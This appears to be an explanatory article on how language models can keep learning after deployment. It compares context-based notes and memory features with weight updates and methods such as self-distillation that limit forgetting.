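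In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of the model has a worked example in its context and acts as the teacher. Another copy answers without the example and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and forgot much less. The method needs a good example but no reward, and it works only if the model can already use that example in context.

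### How deployed systems learn without changing weights

Most deployed models avoid forgetting because their weights don't change. Shenfeld and colleagues describe current models as "largely static once deployed". New information enters through the context, which may include the conversation so far, documents found by a search program (retrieval) or notes saved from earlier sessions. For example, if a company raises its limit for travel expenses, a note with the new figure can go into the context whenever someone asks about the limit, and deleting the note returns the model to its earlier behaviour.

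OpenAI began testing a memory of this kind in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it in April 2025 to draw on past conversations. In September 2025, Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude save files and read them in later sessions. Neither feature requires retraining the model.

A few systems do change their weights after release. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor described retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. This is easier than learning from general conversation because the task is narrow and the reward is clear. Google researchers have proposed a design called Titans, in which part of the network serves as memory and changes its weights as it reads, while the rest stays fixed.

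A system can also combine the two approaches. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a fine-tuned model writes an answer and the original model reads it as context. This adds the new knowledge while keeping the original model's general skills. The original model can also disregard a bad answer. In a pair of examples, it gave about 30% of its attention to a useful answer and 16% to an invented one. The method requires running both models.

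### Whether notes are enough

In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel complained that with language models "you're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". He argued that giving models notes does not solve this, and compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. People learn an instrument by practising and making many small corrections, most of which nobody could write down. Shenfeld and colleagues also want models that keep improving as they work, and see forgetting as a central obstacle.

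The case for notes is strongest for facts, preferences and procedures. A person can read, correct or delete a note, while a fact stored in the weights is much harder to find and change. A company can also serve all its users with one model and keep separate notes for each. Lampinen and colleagues found that models can often use a new fact more flexibly when it is in their context than after fine-tuning on it. But the system has to find the right note when it is needed, and the model has to process the note again each time.

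Wolfe is optimistic about updating weights, because RL already limits forgetting without special methods. In the experiment with seven sets of image questions, RL on one set after another did about as well as training on all of them together. However, a program could check the answers to those questions, which isn't true of many tasks at work.

Notes already seem good enough for much of what an assistant needs to remember, but it is less clear that they can replace practice. Researchers could test this directly by giving two copies of a model the same unfamiliar work for several weeks. One copy would keep notes and the other would update its weights. The researchers would compare how well each copy did the work and how much of its earlier ability it had kept.
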